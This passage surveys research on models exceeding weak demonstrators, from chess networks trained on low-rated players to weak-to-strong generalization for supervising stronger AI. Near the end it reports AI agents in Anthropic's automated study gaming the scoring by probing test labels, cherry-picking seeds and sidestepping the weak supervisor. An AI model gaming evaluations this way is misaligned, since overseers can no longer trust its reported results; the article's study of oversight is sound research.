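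*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's blog post about the experiments, compares this to the language model GPT-3, which answered nonsense questions with more nonsense. When asked how to sporgle a morgle, it replied that you use a sporgle. But when the prompt showed that "yo be real" was an acceptable answer to such questions, GPT-3 could tell them apart from sensible ones. Codex tends to follow buggy code with more bugs, which seems to be the same kind of behavior.

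A normal game gives no indication that the players are especially weak. The average rating in the model's training data was 1,690, while the blog post puts the best model's own strength at about 1,500. The model was probably already imitating players better than itself and falling short because it lacked the ability, as the original Maia models did. Steering it toward even stronger players can't supply ability it never learned. Subtracting the vector still had a huge effect, because the model can easily play below its ability.

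The 99.4% figure might not mean that the model estimated the players to be weak, because the probe was trained on ordinary games and had to choose between two labels even for games this strange. The win rates are better evidence. Adding the vector improved play after random openings and subtracting it made play worse, so the improvement wasn't just a result of disturbing the network. The small gain in normal games is less certain, because Karvonen tried several strengths and sets of layers and reported the best results.

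The vector recovered about half of the win rate that the larger model lost to random openings, 26.5 of 52.9 percentage points. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* leaves open whether the model can't cope with such unusual positions or adding a vector is too crude to recover the rest. The comparison with normal games may also set the target too high. Twenty random moves can give one side a decisive advantage, and a player who normally wins 70% of games has more wins to lose from that luck than to gain.

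Unlike the retrained readouts, the skill vector improves play over whole games, without anyone pointing out which piece or square matters in a particular position. This makes it better evidence that a model can play weakly because a general setting holds back its stronger play. But that stronger play is no better than the model's play in an ordinary game, and this model had also learned from strong players. The vector comes from comparing strong players' games with weaker players' games, and a model trained only on beginners would have had little chance to learn that difference.

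## Models trained only on weak players

Unlike Karvonen, Zhang and colleagues left strong players out of the data. They trained three networks on Lichess games, capping player ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500. The networks capped at 1000 and 1300 played better than anyone they had learned from. This improvement came from how the researchers picked moves from the networks' output, so it doesn't require hidden knowledge.

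### Three models with a rating cap

These networks, called ChessFormers, have 50 million parameters each. Like Karvonen's models, they learned to predict the next character of a game written as text. The text included the result of the game but no ratings, board positions or rules.

To measure a ChessFormer's strength, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. They had first rated those levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by playing them against the original Maia models. A ChessFormer lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

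The researchers repeated the test at several sampling temperatures between 0.001 and 1.5, which control how strongly a model favors its most likely outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model samples each output with the probability it learned, and at 0.001 it almost always picks the most likely one.

| Highest rating in the training data | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 | Better than every player in its data? |
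|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1450 to 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | about 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | similar to the players in its data | No |

The models exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures. The first model's gain was large, since a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect on single moves, in 100 games between the first model and the weakest level of Stockfish:

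| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Plays Stockfish's first choice | Plays one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

A gain of about two percentage points per move can add up, because the model made 38 moves in an average game. Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions and a large difference in a few, probably those where many weak players blunder.

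### Temperature as a vote

If a model gives move a the probability q(a), sampling at temperature τ changes that probability to

q(a)^(1/τ) / Σ q(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all moves b. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power, as in the noisy-choice example, is the same as setting the temperature to 0.25. As τ approaches zero, the most likely move gets all the probability. For an accurate imitator, that is the move most players would choose, so a low temperature works like a vote.

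Suppose 40% of players find the best move in each of two positions. In the first position, the other 60% split evenly among three errors. In the second, they all make the same error. The table shows how often an accurate imitator plays the best move:

| Temperature | Errors split three ways | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 46% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
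| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

The players do equally well in both positions, but the vote is always right in the first and always wrong in the second. In a game with only these two kinds of position, the vote would find the best move more often than the players do if more than 40% of the positions were of the first kind.

ChessFormer's vote is slightly different because the model picks one character at a time. Suppose 40% of players choose the best move, the pawn move e4, and the three errors are all knight moves. Knight moves start with N, so N is the most likely first character, and the model plays a knight move even though e4 is the most popular move.

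### What the theorem requires

Zhang and colleagues' proof that an imitator can't beat its best demonstrator applies only at a temperature of 1. Their main theorem is about lower temperatures. Sampling at every temperature below some threshold beats the best demonstrator if and only if always choosing the most likely action does. The theorem doesn't establish whether choosing the most likely action beats the best demonstrator, but they prove that it does in two special cases.

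In one case, a single demonstrator chooses the best action most of the time and otherwise picks one at random. The best action is then always the most likely one, and this holds even if the demonstrator picks at random most of the time. In the other, each situation has one specialist who acts perfectly, while all the other demonstrators choose at random. For example, if only one of 100 players knows the best move in a position with 20 legal moves, that move gets 5.95% of the choices and every other move gets 4.95%, so the vote picks the best move.

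The theorem assumes unlimited data. With real data, the one-point gap between the best move and any one rival would reach twice its standard error only after about 4,400 records of that position.

Both cases also assume that errors are random, which rules out shared mistakes. Demonstrators can still be biased, as long as their biases differ. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues simulated five demonstrators who sorted points into ten classes. Each made systematic errors because it used a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. A model trained on all five and sampled at a low temperature could beat the best of them if their rules differed enough.

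### Why the third model didn't improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but that a 1500 player isn't a noisy version of a 2000 player. To test this, they measured the entropy of players' choices in positions that appeared more than 100 times, and found that the choices became less varied as the cap rose.

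This is weak support because most positions that occur so frequently come from the opening, where several moves are often about equally good. Players can choose many different moves there without making mistakes, so a vote may have no mistakes to remove.

These models may have played as well as a network of their size can after learning chess from text. All three ChessFormers ended up near 1500 whatever their cap, and so did Karvonen's best model, which was the same size but learned from stronger players. *Tracking vs. Deciding* (Li and Jiang, 2026) points out that such a network has to learn both to reconstruct the board from the moves and to choose a good move, and that these two abilities have contradictory data requirements. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help to separate the explanations. If it beat its cap, a lack of variety couldn't fully explain why the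 smaller network didn't.

The original Maia models show a similar pattern, although they receive the board directly. The model trained on players rated 1100 to 1199 plays at around 1500, a result that Zhang and colleagues say inspired their work. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives that model's rating in fast Lichess games as 1487. But the Maia model trained on players rated around 1900 played hundreds of points below them. Voting seems to help most when the players make many scattered errors, while the network's own limits seem to matter more when it imitates stronger players. Part of the weak model's advantage may also have little to do with move quality, since people get tired or run short of time in fast games and a program doesn't.

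### Whether a vote counts as knowing more

When the vote is right, the better move is already the model's top prediction, so it isn't hidden. The network can produce that move without internally evaluating which moves are good.

In one sense, the model still knows more than its demonstrators. It can estimate what most of them would play in a position that none of them has seen, which no single player knows, and it wins more games as a result. But many of the players find the same moves themselves. A player who makes random errors could get the same benefit by considering a position on ten different days and choosing the most frequent answer, and we wouldn't usually say that this player had learned any chess. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

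A move's share of the vote also doesn't show whether it is right. In the example, the model gives its top move a probability of 60% when that move is the shared error and only 40% when it is the best move. In positions where Maia-2's top choice at its lowest rating is a blunder, lowering the temperature would only make the blunder more likely. If imitating weak players teaches a network to recognize better moves than it plays, the evidence should appear in those positions.

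There are two hints of something beyond voting. Zhang and colleagues mapped ChessFormer's final hidden layer, placing games with similar activations close together. Games with similar winning chances, as estimated by Stockfish, tended to cluster, although the model had never received those estimates. But games with high winning chances also tended to be longer, so the map may partly reflect length. The training text also included results, so tracking who was winning would help the network predict them even if it didn't help it predict moves.

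The other hint comes from Jacob and colleagues, who added search to the original Maia models. Search improved a model's predictions for players at its own level, and improved them more for players rated above those it had learned from. So a model of weak players contains enough information for a search to move it toward stronger play. However, the search runs outside the network and relies on an estimate of who is winning as well as on the imitated moves.

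### Three ways to outperform the data

Weak demonstrators can make up for one another's gaps in ways other than voting. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested each by training language models on paragraphs about a fictional world, written by simulated experts. The researchers had made up the names of all the people and places, so the models couldn't have learned these facts during pretraining.

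Skill denoising works like a vote among the experts a model was trained on. In the experiment, each simulated expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts was right more than 80% of the time when it always chose its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

Skill selection can work even when most people share a misconception, if the people who know a subject write about it more. Suppose one person is right about a topic 90% of the time, and nine others are right 5% of the time and otherwise all repeat the same false claim. If everyone writes equally often, only about 14% of the statements are correct. If each person writes about the topic with a probability equal to their accuracy, about 62% are correct, so the most common answer is right.

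For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampled at its learned probabilities can beat both only if

E[(r(a) − r(b)) · (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward in a situation, g is the probability that a record of that situation comes from that expert, and E is the average over test situations. So the better experts in a situation must tend to appear there more often than the worse ones. In the experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

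Chess may partly meet this condition. A beginner who always plays the same opening reaches its typical positions more often than other beginners, and probably handles them better. But nobody specializes in the traps that all beginners fall into.

In skill generalization, a model combines facts that are split between experts. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born, a model trained on both might be able to say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 combined facts that individual experts did know. It answered 34% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 20% for a simple baseline, and more than 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

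This is the only one of the three in which the right answer appears nowhere in the data. But the experts in this experiment made no errors, so the model had reliable facts to combine. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which would seem to include a model learning to refute a tempting capture from players who never see the refutation.

### Estimating who is skilled

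An earlier method gives the better demonstrators more weight without being told who they are. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced an algorithm called ILEED, which receives only the records and the name of the demonstrator behind each one. It assumes that a demonstrator with expertise ρ, a number between 0 and 1, picks action a with probability

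ρπ*(a) + (1 − ρ)/n

where π* is the best policy and n is the number of available actions. At ρ = 1 the demonstrator follows the best policy, and at ρ = 0 the choice is random. Expertise can vary from one situation to another. ILEED estimates the policy and everyone's expertise together, by looking for the combination that makes the recorded actions most likely.

This can overturn a majority vote. In the earlier position with one shared error, 40 players found the best move and 60 made the error, so a plain vote would favor the error. If the position has four legal moves, and other positions have shown that the 40 players have an expertise of 0.9 and the 60 have an expertise of 0.3, the most likely π* gives the best move 62% and the error 38%.

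Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including chess endgames, and that the resulting policy can outperform even the best demonstrator. But with no outside measure of skill, ILEED estimates people's skill largely from how well a common policy explains their choices. If most players share blind spots across many positions, ILEED may learn those as the best policy and rate the few players who avoid them as unskilled. It also assumes that errors are random, as Zhang and colleagues do in their two cases.

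### Novices corrected by an expert

In *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) studied a novice with a systematic error. They trained small transformers on routes through a 20 by 20 grid in which entering some cells carries a penalty. The expert avoids those cells when doing so is worthwhile. The novice takes the best route to the goal but ignores the penalties, so a vote among novices would still choose a route through the penalty cells. In most of the training data, a novice started alone and an expert took over after two consecutive steps in penalty cells.

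The researchers then tested the models on new pairs of start and goal where the novice's route would cross costly cells. In one version of the data, a marker before each part of a route showed whether the novice or the expert was in control. When only 500 of the 100,000 training routes came entirely from the expert, models trained with these markers found the best route about 30% of the time when prompted with the expert marker, while models trained without markers almost never found it.

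So a model can learn to act like an expert from data in which complete expert routes are very rare, even if the novices all make the same mistake. But these data didn't come only from weak players, because the expert's corrections appeared throughout the other 99.5% of the routes. When Yu and colleagues replaced the corrected routes with uncorrected novice ones, the models did worse in the datasets where at most 5% of the routes came from the expert alone. The result fits the view that stronger knowledge comes from stronger demonstrators. It also shows that skill markers can help a lot, although models trained only on marked routes failed completely when the prompt left out the expert marker.

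### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have examined a chess model trained only on weak players as closely as Jiao and colleagues examined Maia-2, with probes, retrained readouts and steering. Suitable models already exist, including the lowest-rated of the original Maia models and the low-rated models from *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026), which trained a separate small transformer for each band of 100 rating points. *ChessMimic* predicts the game's outcome with a different network, so its move-predicting network gets less training signal about who is winning.

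A skill-conditioned model would be more informative, because it could also learn from how mistakes change with rating. Researchers could retrain Maia-2 from random weights on games between players rated below 1100. Starting from a pretrained model would bring in knowledge from elsewhere, as happens when researchers train strong language models on weak labels. Maia-2 puts everyone below 1100 in a single group, so the new version would need narrower rating groups. Researchers should also train it once with game results and once without, to show how much the results contribute.

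Some low-rated accounts belong to strong players who have just joined or to people who secretly use an engine. Learning better moves can improve a model's predictions even if only a few of the demonstrators are strong, so the researchers would need to exclude new accounts, accounts that later rose far above the rating cap, and accounts caught cheating.

The test positions should be ones where the model's most likely move is a blunder at every rating it was trained on, so that a vote can't find the right move. Each should have a similar-looking partner in which the tempting move is sound. Otherwise, a retrained readout could succeed by learning to avoid captures.

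The probes should try to rank the legal moves by quality, and their rankings should be more accurate than a ranking by the network's output probabilities. They should also be more accurate than rankings from the same probes on two comparison networks, one untrained and one trained to predict random legal moves. Probing for attacked pieces would reveal little, because the network receives the board as input.

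For the interventions, the researchers would retrain the readout on a small number of best moves and test it on kinds of tactics left out of that training. They should use the same examples to retrain the readouts of the comparison networks and of a network trained on an equal number of games by strong players. The strong-player network would show what success looks like. Jiao and colleagues also recorded the share of moves that ignored the relevant fact, which fell from 93.7% to 4.1% when they retrained Maia-2's readout. The same measure would show whether a model trained only on weak players fails to respond to a threat or responds with the wrong move.

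Steering could then test whether the model can outplay the best players in its data. The researchers could build a skill vector like Karvonen's from the model's activations at its highest and lowest ratings, and use a random vector of the same size as a control. If play improved well past the level voting alone reaches, including in positions where nearly all the players make the same mistake, that would be the best evidence so far that a model can learn stronger play than that of the weak players it imitates. If the probes found no more than the output already shows, and the readout learned no faster than on the comparison networks, the shortcut view would be the better explanation, at least for chess networks of that size.

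## Strong models trained on a weak supervisor's labels

In many experiments, researchers have trained a strong language model on a weaker model's labels, and the strong model often becomes more accurate than the weaker one. The labels may simply bring out what the strong model already learned in pretraining. A chess network that starts from random weights and sees only beginners' games has no such earlier knowledge. But the strong model may also do better just because it doesn't copy all of the weaker model's errors, which requires no hidden knowledge.

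Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) started this line of research with the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first published in December 2023. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people.

### Measuring the gain

For each task, Burns and colleagues trained three models. The weak supervisor was a small pretrained model that they fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labeled new examples, with some mistakes. The strong student was a larger pretrained model that they fine-tuned on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the accuracy of the three:

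PGR = (student − supervisor) / (correctly trained student − supervisor)

In an experiment on recognizing objects in photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student trained on its labels 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels 74.9%. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore closed 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels, which is a PGR of 0.42. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

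A worse student can have a higher PGR. One less capable student network was right 60.7% of the time, but training on correct labels would have raised that only to 63.7%, so its PGR was 0.58.

### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modeling

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that had not been trained to be helpful. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 standard datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. In the chess task, the model was given the moves that led to the position in a Lichess puzzle and had to find the best next move. In the reward modeling task, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred.

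| Task | PGR with weak labels alone | As the student gets larger | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | Reinforcing the student's own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | PGR falls | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
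| Reward modeling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low | Extra training on conversations without ratings |

The students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes. In chess, however, some students did worse than they would have with no training on puzzles. The large models could already solve many puzzles because their pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. When a much weaker supervisor labeled the puzzles, the student sometimes lost part of that ability but still outperformed the supervisor. PGR doesn't capture this loss because it measures improvement over the supervisor, not over the student's own starting point. A student can therefore have a positive PGR even if the labels suppressed some of its knowledge.

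### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The student trains to match the weak labels, so with unlimited data it should copy every mistake and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues found that real students copied some of the mistakes in all three tasks. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must agree on some of the supervisor's mistakes.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 in reward modeling, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

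Larger students copied fewer of the weak supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This was unexpected, since a larger network has more capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. That would make sense if the correct answer is easy to compute from a large model's existing representations, while the small model's mistakes are hard to predict from them.

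The researchers' most successful method, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss, takes advantage of this. Let f be the probability that the student gives to "yes", w the probability that the supervisor gives to it, and f̂ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The student then minimizes

(1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and α determines how much the student's own answer counts. This has the same effect as training the student toward a mixture of the two answers. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α = 0, training pulls the student down toward 0.3. With α = 0.75, the value the researchers used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its opinion and becomes slightly more confident. They raised α gradually from zero over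 the first fifth of training, which gave the student time to learn the task from the weak labels before its own opinions counted for much.

With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Most of the improvement came from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the two models were close in size, the method helped little or lowered performance.

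The confidence loss gives the student almost no new information about the task, except that the rounding threshold makes half the answers in each batch "yes", which matches the balance of the datasets. So a student that reaches a PGR of 0.8 must have been able to give much better answers than its labels. That ability could have come from pretraining, but the student could also have gained some of it by smoothing out errors in the labels. The loss would reinforce better answers from either source.

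### Weak labels and salient concepts

Burns and colleagues favor pretraining as the explanation. A model that can write complicated code should also have some idea whether code does what the user asked, so the supervisor doesn't have to teach it to judge code. The weak labels only have to indicate which of the many concepts the model represents is the one people want. The researchers expect this to work best when the concept is salient, meaning easy to elicit from the model.

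One of their two measures of salience was prompting. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly answered examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. Five examples are too few to teach a model much, so the models must already have been able to do most of each task.

The other was a linear probe on the model's final activations, trained on correct labels. On average, it was right 72% of the time before any fine-tuning and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning on labels with mistakes therefore made the true answers easier to read from the activations, closing 6 of the 10 percentage points between the original probe and full fine-tuning. We would expect this if the weak labels made an existing concept more prominent. But most of the weak labels were correct, so the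 model could also have learned something new about the task from them.

Some of the language tasks had probably appeared in pretraining in some form, for example as science questions on internet forums. That can't explain the gain in the photograph experiment, because the student networks had learned from images without any labels. They already had visual features that made different objects easy to tell apart, and the researchers trained only a linear readout on top of those features. The students had no stored answers, so they needed the supervisor's labels to learn which objects belong in which category.

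EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out in its post *weak to strong* that the salience explanation resembles regularization, which keeps a model from fitting every detail of its training data. On that reading, the student doesn't copy the supervisor's mistakes because they are hard for it to represent. Whether this requires the student to have prior knowledge depends on why the mistakes are hard to represent, and two theoretical papers from 2026 give very different answers.

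### Deriving the gain from pretrained features

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the benefit of weak labels by what the student learned in pretraining. In their model, each text is a vector of d numbers, and its quality is the sum of its scores on several tasks. Each score depends only on how far the vector extends in that task's direction. Pretraining has narrowed the target task's direction to a subspace with s dimensions, where s is much smaller than d, but the student hasn't yet learned the direction itself. The supervisor is a small network that specializes in the target task and has nearly learned its direction.

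Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The student generates an input, which almost always lies in the subspace for the target task.
2. The supervisor scores it.
3. A fixed formula transforms the score so that even a faint sign of the right direction affects training.
4. The student's neurons for the task turn slightly toward that direction.

Awano and Suzuki prove that many of these neurons become closely aligned with the right direction after a number of steps that grows roughly as s^(3/2) and doesn't depend on d. For s = 128, this is about 1,400 steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In a simulation with d = 1,024, neurons that started out well enough reached an alignment of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, within 10,000 steps.

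For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same student on labels taken directly from the true scores, using inputs spread over all 1,024 dimensions. After 20 million steps, it hadn't learned the direction, and the training had overwritten much of what it knew about a related task. The student trained on weak labels kept that knowledge. It also chose its own inputs and learned from transformed scores, so the labels weren't the only difference between the two runs. But it can choose relevant inputs only because of pretraining.

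The theorem formalizes the idea that labels can select knowledge a model already has. It doesn't explain why the students in the OpenAI experiment beat their supervisors, because the student's alignment error on the target task can't fall below a limit set partly by the supervisor's own errors. Awano and Suzuki describe their student as surpassing its supervisor because it learns the target task and keeps other abilities that the supervisor, a specialist, never had. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) had already proved in a different framework that a student can generalize beyond weak labels by drawing on latent knowledge from pretraining. Both proofs assume this prior knowledge, so neither can show that real students rely on it.

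### A gain with no prior knowledge

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) obtain a gain in ordinary linear regression. The supervisor learns from noisy but unbiased labels, and the student learns only from the supervisor's predictions on new inputs. The two models can represent the same functions and follow the same training rule, and neither is pretrained. If several sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, the rule picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

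An invented example shows how the student can still outperform its supervisor. Suppose an input has two features. The first is 3 or −3, the second is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The true answer is the first feature, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. The supervisor has learned the weights 1 and 2, so it wrongly counts the second feature and has an average squared error of 4.

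Now the student sees a single label. For the input (3, 1), the supervisor predicts 3 + 2 = 5. Many pairs of weights fit this, and the smallest are 1.5 and 0.5, with an average squared error of 2.5. For the input (3, −1), the supervisor predicts 3 − 2 = 1, and the student gets the weights 0.3 and −0.1, with an error of 4.42. The two cases are equally likely, so the student's error is 3.46 on average:

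| Labels the student receives | Student's average squared error |
|---|---|
| None (both weights stay at zero) | 9 |
| One | 3.46 |
| Two, one from each of the two cases | 4, the same as the supervisor's |

One label isn't enough to determine both of the supervisor's weights. The smallest weights that fit the label rely mostly on the feature that varies more. The supervisor is right about that feature in this example, so the student picks up less of the supervisor's error. If the student also gets a label from the other case, it can recover both weights exactly, and it then copies the whole error.

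Zeinalpour and Najafi prove the general version. With fewer labels than features, the student keeps only part of what the supervisor learned and tends to lose more of it along directions in which the inputs vary little. The student improves on its supervisor if this removes more error than useful signal. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, signal and error shrink alike and there is no gain. Once there are as many labels as features, the student copies the supervisor exactly. In one simulation with 400 features, the student began to outperform its supervisor at about 17 labels. In another, with more noise, it did better than the supervisor with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and then better again.

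*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, by Oliveira and Paquette (2026), also finds a gain without pretraining. Both models are networks with a fixed random first layer, but the student's is wider. For certain targets, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold.

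A student can therefore beat its supervisor even if it knew nothing about the task beforehand. It can do this by not learning some of the errors in its training data, much as a vote among weak players removes some of their individual errors, so a positive performance gap recovered (PGR) alone isn't evidence of latent knowledge.

Researchers could measure how much each mechanism contributes in a language model by fine-tuning a large pretrained model on weak labels, then training a network of the same design from random weights on the same labels. Any gain the second network made over the weak supervisor could only come from filtering out errors. On language tasks that gain would probably be small or negative, because a few thousand labels are not enough to learn to understand text. But pretraining teaches a model to understand the question and often to answer it, so even a large difference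 between the two networks would not show which of these abilities was responsible.

### Which errors the student inherits

The two mechanisms can also work together. What a student filters out depends on which patterns its features make easy to learn, and in a language model pretraining determines those features. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study this filtering for students that are linear in their labels, such as a linear readout on top of a frozen network. In the simplest case, where the student projects the labels onto the functions it can represent,

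student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

The student inherits all of the second term and none of the rest of the supervisor's error. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. We can get the same figures if the supervisor's error splits into parts of 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

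So a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how good a teacher it is. Li and Cai also construct two situations in which the supervisors' labels and the students' answers are identical, but the truth differs. Training on one supervisor's labels lowers the error by 3 in the first and raises it by 1 in the second. Without some correct labels, nobody can tell whether a student's disagreements with its supervisor are improvements. These results cover only linear students, and all the experiments use synthetic data.

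*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly finds that in linear regression, the student copies the supervisor's error in full within what it learns and suppresses it elsewhere.

Burns and colleagues tested how the structure of a supervisor's errors affects the student, using real language model activations on science questions. When the supervisor was a linear model that used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its mistakes and barely improved on it. When they flipped correct labels at random, keeping the number of mistakes the same, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

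In their most extreme test, they made the mistakes trivial to copy by adding a sentence to each prompt that stated the supervisor's opinion and asked for the student's. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05. The students had the same pretrained knowledge and learned from labels with the same mistakes, but now the easiest way to fit the labels was to repeat the opinion in the prompt. A PGR near 0 is therefore no evidence that a student lacks better answers.

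A blog post also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* argues that a strong enough student will eventually learn a very weak supervisor's errors even without such help. Among the model sizes OpenAI tested, however, larger students copied fewer mistakes. But those students had limited data, and with more labels a larger model might well learn to predict its supervisor's mistakes.

### Asking the student for its own opinion

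Later methods rely more directly on what the student already represents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents at the AI company Anthropic. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, much like the reward modeling task that had produced poor results at OpenAI.

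Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses the student's own hidden states. It first shows the student each pair of replies in both orders and trains a truth probe on its activations, without labels, to find a direction that separates the better reply from the worse one. This training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with the weak labels more often.

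The method then compares the probe's answer with the weak label on every training example. It gives more weight to examples where they agree, especially if either is confident, and very little to the rest. The student trains on this reweighted data for one pass. Next, without using any labels, the method makes small random changes to some of the student's weights and moves toward those that make the student's answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places. Finally, it repeats the whole procedure with 16 random seeds and averages the answers, leaving out the most extreme ones.

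The probe is the most direct use of prior knowledge in these experiments, because it reads the student's activations before the student has learned anything from the weak labels. Confidence and consistency alone wouldn't guarantee correct answers, since a model that always preferred the longer reply would also be perfectly consistent. The weak labels help rule out such alternatives, and they don't have to be very accurate to do so because most of them are right. The probe's contribution to the 0.93 is less clear, since the method also includes reweighting, random search and averaging, each of which could help by removing errors.

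The scores are also somewhat too high as a measure of what weak labels can achieve. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they learned about the correct test labels indirectly. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, or changed one prediction at a time to find the correct answer. On other tasks, they ignored the supervisor, for example by running code to see whether it worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

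A better test is whether the methods work on tasks that the agents hadn't optimized them for. The researchers applied the two best methods to judging solutions to math and programming problems, adjusting only their settings:

| Method | PGR on chat preferences | PGR on math | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| A second top method | Not given separately | 0.75 | Below 0 |

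Wen and colleagues think the second method failed on code because it relies heavily on the answers the student gives before fine-tuning, which were much worse for code than for math. This supports the view that the method draws on what the student already knows. A method that only smoothed out mistakes in the labels would be less likely to fail when the student's initial answers are poor.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about which replies people find helpful. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 percentage points, which is within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the method they tested had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method.

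That method asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders, and estimates how reliable the weak labels are for each kind of example. It then combines the two opinions using Bayes' rule. Suppose the weak label favors reply B, and such labels are right 70% of the time. If the student gives reply A a probability of 80%, the combined probability of A is

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

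so the method overrules the weak label. If the student gives A only 55%, the combined probability is 34% and the weak label stands. The student then trains on these combined labels, and the method repeats the process using the student's improved answers.

On the production data, the large model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the model knew, since they only asked it to answer A or B with a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences. This is plausible, but we would also expect weak preferences if the model had little useful knowledge of which replies these people preferred, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

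Other work has also found these methods unreliable. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that try to bring out a model's knowledge without labels, or with labels only for easy examples. It used datasets built around three realistic difficulties, and no method did well on all three.

### From weak models to fallible people

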